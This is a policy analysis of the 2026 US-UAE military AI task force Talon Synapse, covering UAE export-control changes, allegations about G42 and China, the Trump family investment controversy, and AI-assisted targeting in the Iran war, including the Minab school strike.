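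The chips came slowly. In May 2026 the UAE ambassador announced that a first batch had arrived, but did not say how many chips it contained (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*).

### What Country Group A:5 changed

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, a list of mostly close American allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, explained the move in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including in the Iran war. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to invest in American data centres.

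An American exporter first checks the department's control list to see whether a product needs a licence for a given country. If it does, a licence exception may still allow the exporter to ship it without applying, as long as certain conditions are met. The available exceptions depend on the country's group. The UAE's move to A:5 therefore took no products off the control list, but it opened more ways to ship them there without an application. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) made this point against press reports that described the goods as licence-free.

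The most important of these exceptions is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many military items on the Commerce list, some satellites, and goods with both civilian and military uses. For the UAE, the department limited both STA and licence-free AI chips to approved recipients, but the two lists of recipients differ.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Items under STA |
|---|---|---|
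| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Available, with conditions |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Not available |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Available, with conditions |
| MGX | Licence needed, but Commerce intends to review applications favourably | Not available |
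| Other companies, including state-owned ones such as EDGE | Licence needed unless Commerce approves the company | Not available unless Commerce approves the company |

As of 10 July, a seller no longer needs a licence to supply the Emirati armed forces with Nvidia servers, for example to run a program that reads satellite images, provided that the armed forces are both the final recipient and the only users. If an Emirati contractor that Commerce has not approved also uses the servers, the seller still needs a licence, because every end user has to be on the list. This could matter to Talon Synapse if the Emirati side relies on local companies for its software.

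Much the same rules apply to military spare parts on the Commerce list. The Emirati air force can receive them under STA if the exporter meets the conditions and keeps records, but a private repair company in Abu Dhabi generally can't. STA can also cover the release of controlled technology to Emirati nationals, which could help engineers from the two countries work together. It does not give access to classified information, which has its own rules.

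In July the Commerce Department also removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict exports related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles. While the UAE was in these groups, American companies could not use the exception for temporary exports to show certain drones at an Emirati arms fair. Americans also faced special restrictions on helping with missiles and drones that could fly at least 300 kilometres. Those restrictions no longer apply, but products controlled for missile technology reasons still need a licence or another exception because STA does not cover them.

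Fighter aircraft, most missiles and other major weapons fall under separate State Department rules, which the July decision did not change. The government can still require a licence when it objects to a particular buyer or use.

Commerce expected the controversial change to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but one application can cover thousands of chips. Just Security describes G42's new access as "near-unfettered". That is fair for chips until April 2027, but G42 did not get the Emirati government's wider access to military and dual-use goods.

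G42 and Core42 have until 6 April to become American companies if they want to keep their status without a new application. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to do so, with mostly American owners, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post. Under the rule, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on applications from other companies and must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, but need not consult the Pentagon.

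### Fears that technology will reach China

The most serious allegation against G42 is that it passed technology to Huawei that China's military used to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022. According to Middle East Eye's summary of the report, the technology included software to optimise a missile's flight. American officials feared that it would give Chinese pilots an advantage in a war over Taiwan.

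The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and even FDD, which wanted Washington to consider suspending technology transfers over the report, called it unconfirmed. It was unclear whether G42 knew how China's military would use the software, and the UAE may not have broken any law. If the transfer happened in or before 2022, it could be consistent with G42's claim that the company turned away from Chinese partners that year. The report is therefore stronger evidence of what G42 did in the past than of what it does now.

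In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that intercepted communications showed China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms, according to a passage quoted in Warren's August letter to the commerce secretary (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). This would make G42 a target of Chinese espionage, but it doesn't show that the company agreed to help.

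The UAE is also a major trading hub, and goods that pass through its ports can be hard to track. Warren wrote that controlled technology had long passed through the country on its way to China and the Middle East. She added that the UAE was the only country in A:5 that belonged to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that it had not tried to join any.

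The Commerce Department responds that the UAE has become a regional leader in trade controls and that an American export control officer works there with local authorities. In its rule, the department also acknowledges that illicit buyers may try to exploit the UAE's new status. Al Otaiba had told an audience in May that the UAE had "a gold standard for securing advanced technology", with oversight by both governments. That oversight is formally established, but neither he nor the department published inspection results that would let outsiders judge how well it works.

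Some of the department's own staff were apparently unconvinced. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported in July that the administration had ignored warnings from career officials, citing five unnamed people, three of them former officials who knew about the staff's reports. Warren asked for the analysis in her letter, and its release would settle much of this question.

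Chips can be diverted without leaving the country if a Chinese company rents computing time in an Emirati data centre and uses them over the internet. Just Security argued that the July rule had removed the limits on such rentals, because the government had imposed them as conditions of export licences that G42 no longer needed. In November 2026 the department responded to the general problem with new restrictions on chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It also added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, but not for the UAE.

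Michael Sobolik of the conservative Hudson Institute praised the UAE's help in the war but said this did not show that the country could keep a data centre secure. His objection also applies to military AI, since even a trustworthy partner can lose data to a skilled hacker.

### The investment in the Trump family's company

In January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration, investors tied to the UAE bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, reportedly for $500 million. Its founders include Trump's three sons and two sons of Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy to the Middle East. The Wall Street Journal revealed a year later that Tahnoon had been involved in the purchase, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

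David Wachsman, a spokesman for World Liberty Financial, said the company had made the deal because it was best for its growth. He said that Trump and Witkoff had no role in it, and that any claim that the deal was connected to the administration's chip decisions was "100% false". The White House said that Trump's children managed his assets in a trust and that he had no conflict of interest. A person close to Witkoff said Witkoff had been briefed on the negotiations over G42 but had not taken part in them.

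According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX later provided another connection when it used USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty Financial, to pay for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. The issuer usually invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest, so a customer with $2 billion is valuable.

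Warren called the July export decision a "corrupt deal" and asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify. She said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) that Trump had gained $263 million in connection with the 49% stake. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic representative from California, said the decision might be an "illegal pay-to-play scheme". Neither lawmaker has produced evidence that anyone exchanged the investment for chips.

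The critics' case rests largely on timing. Tahnoon's side invested in World Liberty Financial in January 2025, he reportedly pressed American officials for chips afterwards, and the administration then gave G42 much of what it wanted, apparently against the advice of its own staff. But the Biden administration had already named the UAE a Major Defense Partner and supported Microsoft's investment in G42. G42 also waited ten months after the World Liberty investment for its first approval, which was smaller than it had requested. The war gave the administration another reason to reward the UAE. According to The Jerusalem Post, Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the fighting began and pointed out that India had gained trade benefits from the same defence status. The investment may still have influenced the administration, but the timing is weaker evidence of this than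 it first appears.

Attempts to investigate had made little progress by the summer of 2026. In September 2025 Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin asked for an inquiry into Witkoff and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. The State Department's watchdog replied in December with what looked like a standard letter and did not commit to an inquiry, according to Middle East Eye. In February 2026 Warren introduced a resolution condemning the chip sales and calling for their reversal (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026)).

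In the *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), the Emirati ambassador said the July decision built on decades of cooperation under six American presidents and would open the way to joint research and a stronger defence partnership. CENTCOM announced Talon Synapse 18 days later. On 5 August, Warren asked Lutnick whether the Defense Department had helped analyse the risks of the new export status, and whether any agency had objected to it.

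## AI and attacks on infrastructure in the 2026 Iran war

The idea for Talon Synapse predates the war, but the war gave both partners urgent reasons to want all three kinds of work that CENTCOM announced in July. American staff had to sort data on thousands of possible targets, Iran attacked Emirati infrastructure, and merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz came under fire.

### The war from February to December

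The opening strikes on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Israel, American forces and the Arab Gulf states. On 1 March, a drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six Army Reserve soldiers. An unpublished Army report describes Iran's first salvos as "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II", according to a CBS News article republished in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). American and partner forces intercepted most of the weapons, but nobody detected the drone that hit Port Shuaiba.

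Major combat lasted 38 days. In that time, American forces flew more than 10,200 sorties and carried out over 13,500 strikes, according to Cooper's written testimony to the Senate, *Statement for the Record* (2026). A ceasefire began on 7 April. The administration told Congress that hostilities had "terminated", although the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and the two sides exchanged fire again in May, as CBS News (2026) reported.

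In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war, but the fighting soon resumed. CENTCOM (2026) counted 13 consecutive nights of American strikes up to 23 July, which puts the first on 11 July. On 28 July, the day it announced Talon Synapse, CENTCOM also reported joint strikes with Saudi forces on Iran-backed groups in Iraq. Iran tried to hit American forces with missiles that day, and CENTCOM responded on 29 July with what it called a heavy wave of strikes.

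The blockade was still in place in mid-August, when Cooper visited the UAE and five other countries, according to the Associated Press' *US top Middle East commander visits deployed aircraft carrier* (2026). On 31 August, almost five months after the April ceasefire began, the UAE condemned a "hostile Iranian attack on the country" in a statement listed by the UAE Embassy (2026) in Washington.

Diplomacy picked up in the autumn. On 8 November, President Trump said that new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). On 1 December, he said the United States no longer needed an agreement. The same day, Iranian officials said that they had plans to end the blockade, and that if Iran could not export oil, no one in the region would.

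On 7 December ABC News reported that the talks were still stalled. A British service that warns merchant ships had recorded six incidents involving tankers in the area since 4 December and classified five of them as attacks.

### The AI systems that officials have confirmed

On 11 March, Cooper described his command's use of AI in a five-minute video that CENTCOM (2026) published. American forces had by then struck more than 5,500 targets. Cooper said "a variety of advanced AI tools" sifted large amounts of data in seconds and could shorten some processes from hours or days to seconds. He added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A month later, he said at a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

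He did not name any products, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, named two systems when he testified to a House subcommittee on 14 May. According to his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), both had supported Epic Fury since February. The Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, helps staff find targets and plan strikes. The War Data Platform prepares data for use across the military, including logistics and personnel records.

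Stanley said the number of Maven users had grown fourfold, to more than 50,000, and the amount of data the AI took in each day had grown eightfold. He said his teams had connected Maven to new sources of signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. When CENTCOM asked for commercial data, they supplied it in under 24 hours.

His claims about speed are harder to interpret. He wrote that the two systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and on the next page that the time needed to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. He was probably describing two different steps. Software can search a large archive in seconds, but people still need hours to agree which targets to strike, in what order and with which aircraft. Neither Stanley nor Cooper explained how the improvement was measured or said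 how often the tools were wrong.

Stanley also credited the systems with enabling strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets". This figure is close to Cooper's total for the whole campaign, so Stanley can hardly have meant that Maven found every target. He seems to have counted any target that passed through the software, including those that analysts had put on file years earlier.

The evidence that the military used commercial language models is weaker. Stanley's testimony does not mention Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, but several news organisations reported that the military used it in the war. The reports were awkward for both sides because the Pentagon had recently designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the terms of use for its technology, and the company had sued.

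Accounts of what Claude did also conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times, in an article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reported that Claude works with Maven but "does not directly create targets". A source close to Anthropic similarly said in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively but that it did not draw up target lists. Part of this disagreement may be about wording, since a model that summarises reports and reorders a list of sites has influenced the list even if every site on it was already in a database.

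### From sensor data to a human decision

Maven began in 2017 with the narrower aim of helping analysts who spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small details that might indicate a threat. Engineers built software that scanned the video and alerted the analysts when an object of interest appeared. According to Stanley, the software worked but was not enough, because the analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens. Maven's engineers then worked alongside its users, and the current system brings the information together in one place.

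In general terms, the system takes in data from drones, satellites and intercepted signals, along with existing military records. Software picks out possible targets, compares them with those records and gives staff a list of proposals. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons. People are supposed to check what is at the site and whether an attack would be lawful, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.

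The quality of this process depends heavily on the records. A camera can show a building and a wall around it, but the label "naval base" may come from a ten-year-old database entry. If the software gives a site a high priority because of that label, the proposal looks like a new finding even though much of it comes from the old entry.

The military also used AI for defence. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said in HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury* that his staff had used it to warn the crews of Reaper drones and other aircraft about Iranian threats. The warnings came from Top Secret intelligence, which had previously taken people 20 to 30 minutes to get to a crew. Nine crew members used AI bots to convert the data to Secret, a lower classification level that the aircraft could receive.

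Conley said this put people "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". A person on the loop supervises an automated process and can step in, whereas a person in the loop has to act before the process can continue. Cooper's promise was about decisions to shoot, so Conley's account does not contradict it. But it shows that the military was already using software to help decide what people with a lower clearance may see. A joint team with the Emiratis could use a similar tool, although releasing information to a foreign government requires a separate decision.

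### The school in Minab

The most serious error in which AI allegedly played a role was the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

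The school stood across from a naval base, on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 it had its own entrances and was walled off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. In 2026 the database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

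These details come from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who spoke to Bloomberg. Erfan (2026) summarises the findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The Oman Observer article adds that the entry may have gone uncorrected because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps targeting data, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China rather than on Iran's navy. Intelligence officers are expected to check the agency's old data against newer imagery.

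Time was short on 28 February, as American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven's recommendations included the school's site, and some CENTCOM staff trusted the recommendations too much. They reportedly expected Maven to detect that the intelligence on Minab was outdated or inconsistent, but it did not.

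Three of CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account in July. They said that the target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had repeatedly ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because software can easily flag a record as years old but has much more difficulty recognising that a picture of a playground contradicts a site's label. The difference matters for preventing another such strike, since Bloomberg's sources imply that the software needed a better check, while CNN's describe a check that officials chose to skip.

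Civilians also had little protection outside the software. Defense Secretary Hegseth had made cuts of about 90% to the Pentagon offices that work to prevent civilian deaths, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human error rather than AI for the school strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. This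 suggests the check was technically possible, but does not prove the earlier version was defective.

Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI overstates the evidence in his article. The mistake began when people recorded a correction in the wrong place. AI then appears to have helped move the outdated entry onto a strike list before anyone checked it. Cooper's assurance about final decisions settles little here, because a person could have approved the target without the time or information to see that it was a school.

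The Pentagon has said very little about the strike. In March a White House spokeswoman told NPR (2026) that the investigation was continuing and that the United States "does not target civilians", while the Pentagon did not answer NPR's questions. A US official and another person told The Washington Post (2026) that the first inquiry appeared to show that the United States was responsible. President Trump had initially suggested that Iran was to blame, and more than four months after the strike the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility, according to the Associated Press (2026).

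Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official said the delay that followed was because the failures went back years and needed further study. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials wanted to wait until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date as of 23 October. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell how much weight investigators gave to Maven.

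On 4 December an American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. CENTCOM did not mention AI in its statement, and the investigation is continuing.

### Iranian attacks on the Emirates

Emirati forces intercepted thousands of Iranian drones, missiles and other projectiles, according to DefenseScoop. Cooper wrote in May that American and partner air defences had intercepted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and over 6,000 one-way attack drones aimed at US forces, Israel and Arab countries. His totals do not separate out the UAE's share, and they exclude the weapons that got through, so they do not show what proportion the defenders stopped.

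In the first days of its attacks, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. By 10 March its drone attacks had fallen by 83% and its missile attacks by 90%, according to Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Cooper later attributed the limited damage mainly to a shared air defence network. Small teams of American soldiers worked inside partner units that operate Patriot missiles to make sure that warnings arrived promptly and that the two forces' rules for firing did not conflict. A centre in Qatar, staffed mostly by partner countries, linked the national headquarters.

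Cooper set up much of this network himself, so his praise is not independent. The network is still a useful precedent for Talon Synapse, because American and Gulf personnel shared warnings quickly during a war. But missile warnings are probably easier to share than most intelligence, because both partners need them immediately and they are of little use to a foreign intelligence service a few minutes later.

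Iran's attacks caused damage in the UAE even when the defences worked, as when falling debris damaged the Habshan gas plant. A hit on a power station can also affect the water supply, since many Emirati plants produce both electricity and desalinated water. On 6 December, an unidentified projectile struck a tanker anchored off Khor Fakkan, a port on the Gulf of Oman that ships can use without passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The crew were safe, but the incident showed that ships outside the strait were also at risk.

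Better detection software might have given a warning at Port Shuaiba, though the public evidence doesn't show why the drone there went unnoticed.

In the first days of the war, Iranian drones and missiles also targeted commercial data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to Stanley. DefenseScoop describes the Emirati targets as American data processing facilities. Stanley thought Iran wanted to make up for its weakness in AI by attacking the buildings AI depends on. That may be right, but Iran may simply have wanted to hurt American business in the Gulf.

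A bank or government office that rents cloud computing usually has no duplicate of the cloud company's machines. Cloud companies prepare for accidents by spreading customers' data over several sites, so that if one loses power the others can take over. This works well for a fire or a failed generator, but an attack on several sites in one region can disable the main machines and the backups together. Customers then have to move their work to another country, and some cannot do so quickly or are legally required to keep their data at home.

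The Pentagon's response is to build more computing capacity of its own. Stanley described large national centres in the United States, linked to regional ones that could, for example, adapt AI models to local dialects in the signals CENTCOM intercepts. The smallest units would be mobile, with up to one megawatt each, and could analyse drone video without an outside connection. Stargate UAE, the data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, is a thousand times larger and cannot be moved. Talon Synapse will work in the same city, within range of Iranian missiles. CENTCOM did not say in its July release whether the unit's software will run in commercial data centres, on military machines or on both.

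### The Emirati contribution

According to DefenseScoop, UAE forces not only defended their country but also took part in joint strikes on Iran's weapons, gave the United States data and intelligence, acted against Iran-linked networks inside the Emirates, and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz.

American officials have been less specific. In his May testimony, Cooper said unnamed regional partners had joined "both offensive and defensive operations against Iran". He separately praised the UAE for its aid to Gaza and for fighting beside American forces in the past, but did not say it had struck Iran. CENTCOM sometimes names an Arab partner in an attack, as it did with Saudi Arabia in July, though those strikes were in Iraq. The DefenseScoop article gives no dates or targets for the Emirati strikes. The UAE's role in air defence is therefore better documented than its role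 in attacks on Iran.

In return, the UAE got weapons sooner. Cooper said deliveries to the UAE, Israel and Bahrain had sped up since the war began. A new CENTCOM arms sales office had helped speed up the supply of 136,000 munitions to partners across the region and handled 69 urgent requests. The export decision of July 2026 also benefited the UAE.

Of these contributions, the data and intelligence are closest to the work planned for Talon Synapse. Emirati analysts may know things about Iran's coast and shipping that Americans do not. They could notice that a building on an old target list has changed its use. An American analyst noticed such a change at Minab in 2019, but it made no difference because the correction never reached the main database. An Emirati correction would also have to reach that database, and would first have to cross from one country's system to the other's.

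## The announcement of July 2026 and the launch that followed

Officials have said very little in public about Talon Synapse. CENTCOM issued a release of five short paragraphs, its spokesman added a few remarks, and most later reports repeat the release or those remarks. The reports agree on the plan but conflict over who proposed the unit, when the two governments settled its terms and whether it has opened.

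### From an idea to an announcement

CENTCOM traced the unit to 2025, when Cooper and Tahnoon discussed "potentially forming" it. In June 2026 the command met AI industry leaders and Emirati defence officials on a trip to the region. CENTCOM gave no exact date for either event.

An analysis by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI) traces the idea to September 2025, a date that fits CENTCOM's account. That month Cooper made his first official visit to the UAE as commander and met Tahnoon and Lt. Gen. Issa Saif al-Mazrouei, the chief of staff of the Emirati armed forces. The analysis doesn't describe what they discussed. If AI came up, al-Mazrouei's presence would matter, because Tahnoon commands no troops and the armed forces may have to supply some of the Emirati staff.

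AGSI's paper also mentions two other meetings as background. In March 2025 Tahnoon visited Washington and met Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser, and John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA. A year later, Defense Department officials attended the first interagency meeting of a US-UAE working group on AI. The paper interprets their attendance as a sign that a military track was developing beside the commercial one. That may be right, but the meeting was about security and licensing rules for American chips. The Defense Department routinely helps to review export licences for sensitive goods, so its officials had a reason to attend whether or not anyone had mentioned a joint unit.

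Accounts differ on whose idea the task force was. The National's *UAE and US to develop AI military applications* (2026) reports that CENTCOM said Tahnoon had raised it. CENTCOM's release credits neither Tahnoon nor Cooper. Hawkins, the command's spokesman, told DefenseScoop that senior American and Emirati military leaders had "long envisioned" the initiative. Cooper had been in command for less than a year, so either the idea is older than his talks with Tahnoon or Hawkins overstated how long leaders had been considering it.

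If Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, proposed the unit, he asked the American military for a project that might one day buy what his company sells. If Cooper proposed it, Talon Synapse looks more like the latest of his small technology teams. The release is the better evidence, because The National attributed its version to CENTCOM and the published text doesn't support that version. A CENTCOM official could still have told the newspaper more than the command put in writing.

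The June trip is just as unclear. DefenseScoop wrote that the idea "surfaced again" there, as if it had been dormant, but The National wrote that the participants discussed details, which suggests a plan well under way. CENTCOM did not identify the companies or say whether they were American or Emirati. Given the dispute in Washington over G42, it would be useful to know whether that company took part.

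### What the release contains and leaves out

CENTCOM did not explain the name it announced on 28 July. The falcon on the Emirati coat of arms may have inspired "Talon", the claw of a bird of prey. "Synapse", the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, presumably refers to AI, whose neural networks take their name from the brain.

The rest of the release is easier to follow, but it leaves a gap on almost every subject it raises.

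| Subject | What CENTCOM announced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Abu Dhabi | The site, and which country runs it |
| Staff | About 20 Americans and Emiratis | How many from each country, and whether they are troops, civil servants or contractors |
| Skills | AI, data and cybersecurity | Any specialists in intelligence, power plants or shipping |
| Leadership | Nothing | The commander, and the line of command in each country |
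| Work | Intelligence support, critical infrastructure, regional monitoring | Products, users and deadlines |
| Industry | The June meeting | Companies and contracts |
| Money | Nothing | The budget and each country's share |
| Legal basis | "An agreement" with the UAE | The text |
| Timing | A formal launch "in the coming weeks" | The launch date, and how long the unit will last |

Some of these gaps are ordinary. Military press offices rarely publish the address of a small team, especially in a city within range of enemy missiles, and a unit that has not opened may not have chosen its products. The missing line of command is more serious. If an American engineer wanted to spend the next month on a translation tool and an Emirati colleague wanted to protect a power station, someone would have to choose. The release does not indicate whether that person would be American or Emirati, or whether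 each side would have its own chief.

The lack of information about funding also matters, because CENTCOM usually depends on the military services for large purchases. Twenty salaries cost little, but a tool for hundreds of analysts needs licences, computers and people to maintain it. The UAE could easily pay for all of this, but it would then presumably expect a large say in what the team built.

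CENTCOM said the task force would accelerate the "development" of military AI applications and focus on "integrating" them. Developing an application means writing or training new software, while integrating it means connecting existing software to a military's data and screens. A team of 20 could do some of both, but integration is more realistic at that size. DefenseScoop also reported that the team would deploy "joint assets" to monitor the region, but nothing in the release suggests that it will have drones, ships or sensors of its own.

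Cooper promised to deliver AI advances "to our warfighters", and Hawkins spoke of equipping "our troops" and keeping CENTCOM effective. Both men were addressing an American audience, so the word "our" may not be significant, but neither explained what Emirati forces would get. Access to Emirati data is an obvious gain for the Americans, and the former senior defence official who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop asked what the UAE would receive in return.

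### The unsigned memorandum

On 28 July CENTCOM announced "an agreement". The same day, Hawkins told DefenseScoop that the first step in launching the unit was "finalizing a memorandum of understanding", which the two sides were working to sign "in the weeks ahead". Both statements can be true if the governments had agreed to create the task force but had not finished writing down how it would work.

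According to AGSI's analysis, the two sides finalised the agreement in June, which is harder to reconcile with Hawkins's account. The analysis cites no source for this. Hawkins's account is more credible because he spoke on the record for one of the two parties, and "finalizing" implies that the text was unfinished. AGSI may have meant a decision in principle on the June trip, or may have assumed that the trip ended in an agreement because an announcement followed.

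Cooper most likely did not sign the memorandum during his ten-day trip to the Middle East in the first half of August, although he met civilian and military leaders in the UAE, among other countries. CENTCOM (2026) published an account of the trip on 15 August that covers a change of command in Jordan, re-enlistments he oversaw and his speech on an aircraft carrier, but not Talon Synapse. An account that included re-enlistments would probably have mentioned the signing of what Cooper had called a historic milestone. Someone else could have signed the memorandum later.

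As of early December 2026, no CENTCOM, Pentagon or Emirati record of a signature has been found. Governments often leave such memorandums unpublished, so the missing text is weak evidence that the two sides never signed. Without the text, though, nobody outside the two governments can check what each has promised.

### Whether the task force has opened

In the third week of August, Express News' *US and UAE announce the establishment of a military AI task force* (2026), an Urdu-language report from Pakistan, cited unnamed Emirati officials who said the unit would formally begin work soon. The officials also gave its size, location and areas of work, all of which CENTCOM had announced in July. No original Emirati statement has surfaced, so it is unclear whether the officials said anything new or whether the report simply reached Pakistan through the Emirati press.

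On 22 August Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, also wrote that the launch was expected "in the coming weeks". This is weak evidence that the unit had not yet opened, because most of the article follows CENTCOM's July wording. It even places the June trip "last month", which was correct in July but wrong by late August. The newspaper may have had no new information. An undated article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East is also weak evidence, because it describes the task force as already established and then reports that it will launch in the coming weeks.

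The only known claim that the launch took place is in an AGSI analysis, which dates it to late August and again gives no source. It also calls Cooper a vice admiral, a rank he no longer holds, and dates the UAE's new export status to mid-July, although the Commerce Department granted it on 10 July. These are small errors in a useful article, but the launch date could be a similar mistake. Headlines may have contributed to it. UAE Preferred's *US and UAE Launch First Bilateral AI Task Force*, for instance, has "launch" in its title, although the text describes an announcement. An analyst who read a few such stories in August could easily have concluded that the unit had opened.

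CENTCOM's *Public Releases*, the command's list of its statements, includes nothing on a signing or a launch between 23 July and 1 September. It does include the change of command at the regional air force headquarters and a similar ceremony for special operations forces, so CENTCOM was not publishing only combat news. However, it issued no releases between 15 August and 1 September, so a launch in late August would have fallen within that gap.

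The unit may have opened quietly for security reasons. On 31 August the UAE condemned an Iranian attack on its territory, and the next day CENTCOM announced that it had completed strikes on Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A ceremony in Abu Dhabi that week would have drawn attention to a team that Iran might want to attack. But CENTCOM had already published the unit's name, city and approximate size, so it can't have regarded the whole project as secret.

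As of early December 2026, no known statement from CENTCOM, the Pentagon or WAM, the Emirati state news agency, confirms a launch. No report of a commander, a product, an exercise or a visit by an official has emerged since September. News outlets could have missed a notice, particularly one in Arabic, and a software team has less to show than a drone squadron. AGSI's date may therefore be right, but it needs a second source. Only the plan to launch in the weeks after 28 July is confirmed.

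Even if the launch were confirmed, the team might not be ready to work. Its staff might still lack computers they are allowed to use, for example. DefenseScoop wrote in July that the unit would "soon be fully operational", but CENTCOM had promised only a formal launch. Task Force 59 reached full operational capability in 2023, more than a year after it opened.

### The claim to be the first

CENTCOM called Talon Synapse "the first bilateral task force" for speeding up the development of military AI, but did not specify whether it meant the first for the command, for the United States or for any two countries. Gulf News and UAE Preferred both called it the world's first without offering evidence. Verifying that claim would require ruling out a similar unit between every other pair of countries, including those that keep their military AI work secret.

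The United States had worked with individual partner countries on military AI before Talon Synapse. In 2019 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Singapore's defence technology agency agreed to work together on AI for disaster relief. In December 2020 the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its British counterpart, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, signed a partnership on autonomy and AI. The British partnership is probably the closest precedent, because its researchers combined software from both countries and demonstrated it for military use. But neither agreement created a joint task force under a military command.

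AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, is more ambitious. In April 2023 its members jointly tested AI on drones and ground vehicles in Britain. AUKUS has three members, so it doesn't contradict CENTCOM's claim, but the claim would be harder to defend without the word "bilateral".

Israel would be the most likely rival within CENTCOM's region. Autonomy Global's *AI-Driven Alliance* cites unnamed sources who describe close cooperation between the command and Israeli forces, which helped defend Israel against Iranian ballistic missiles in the 12-day war of 2025. They also say CENTCOM uses AI to process surveillance data and handle many more targets than before. Neither the cooperation nor this use of AI amounts to a joint AI unit, and the sources do not describe one.

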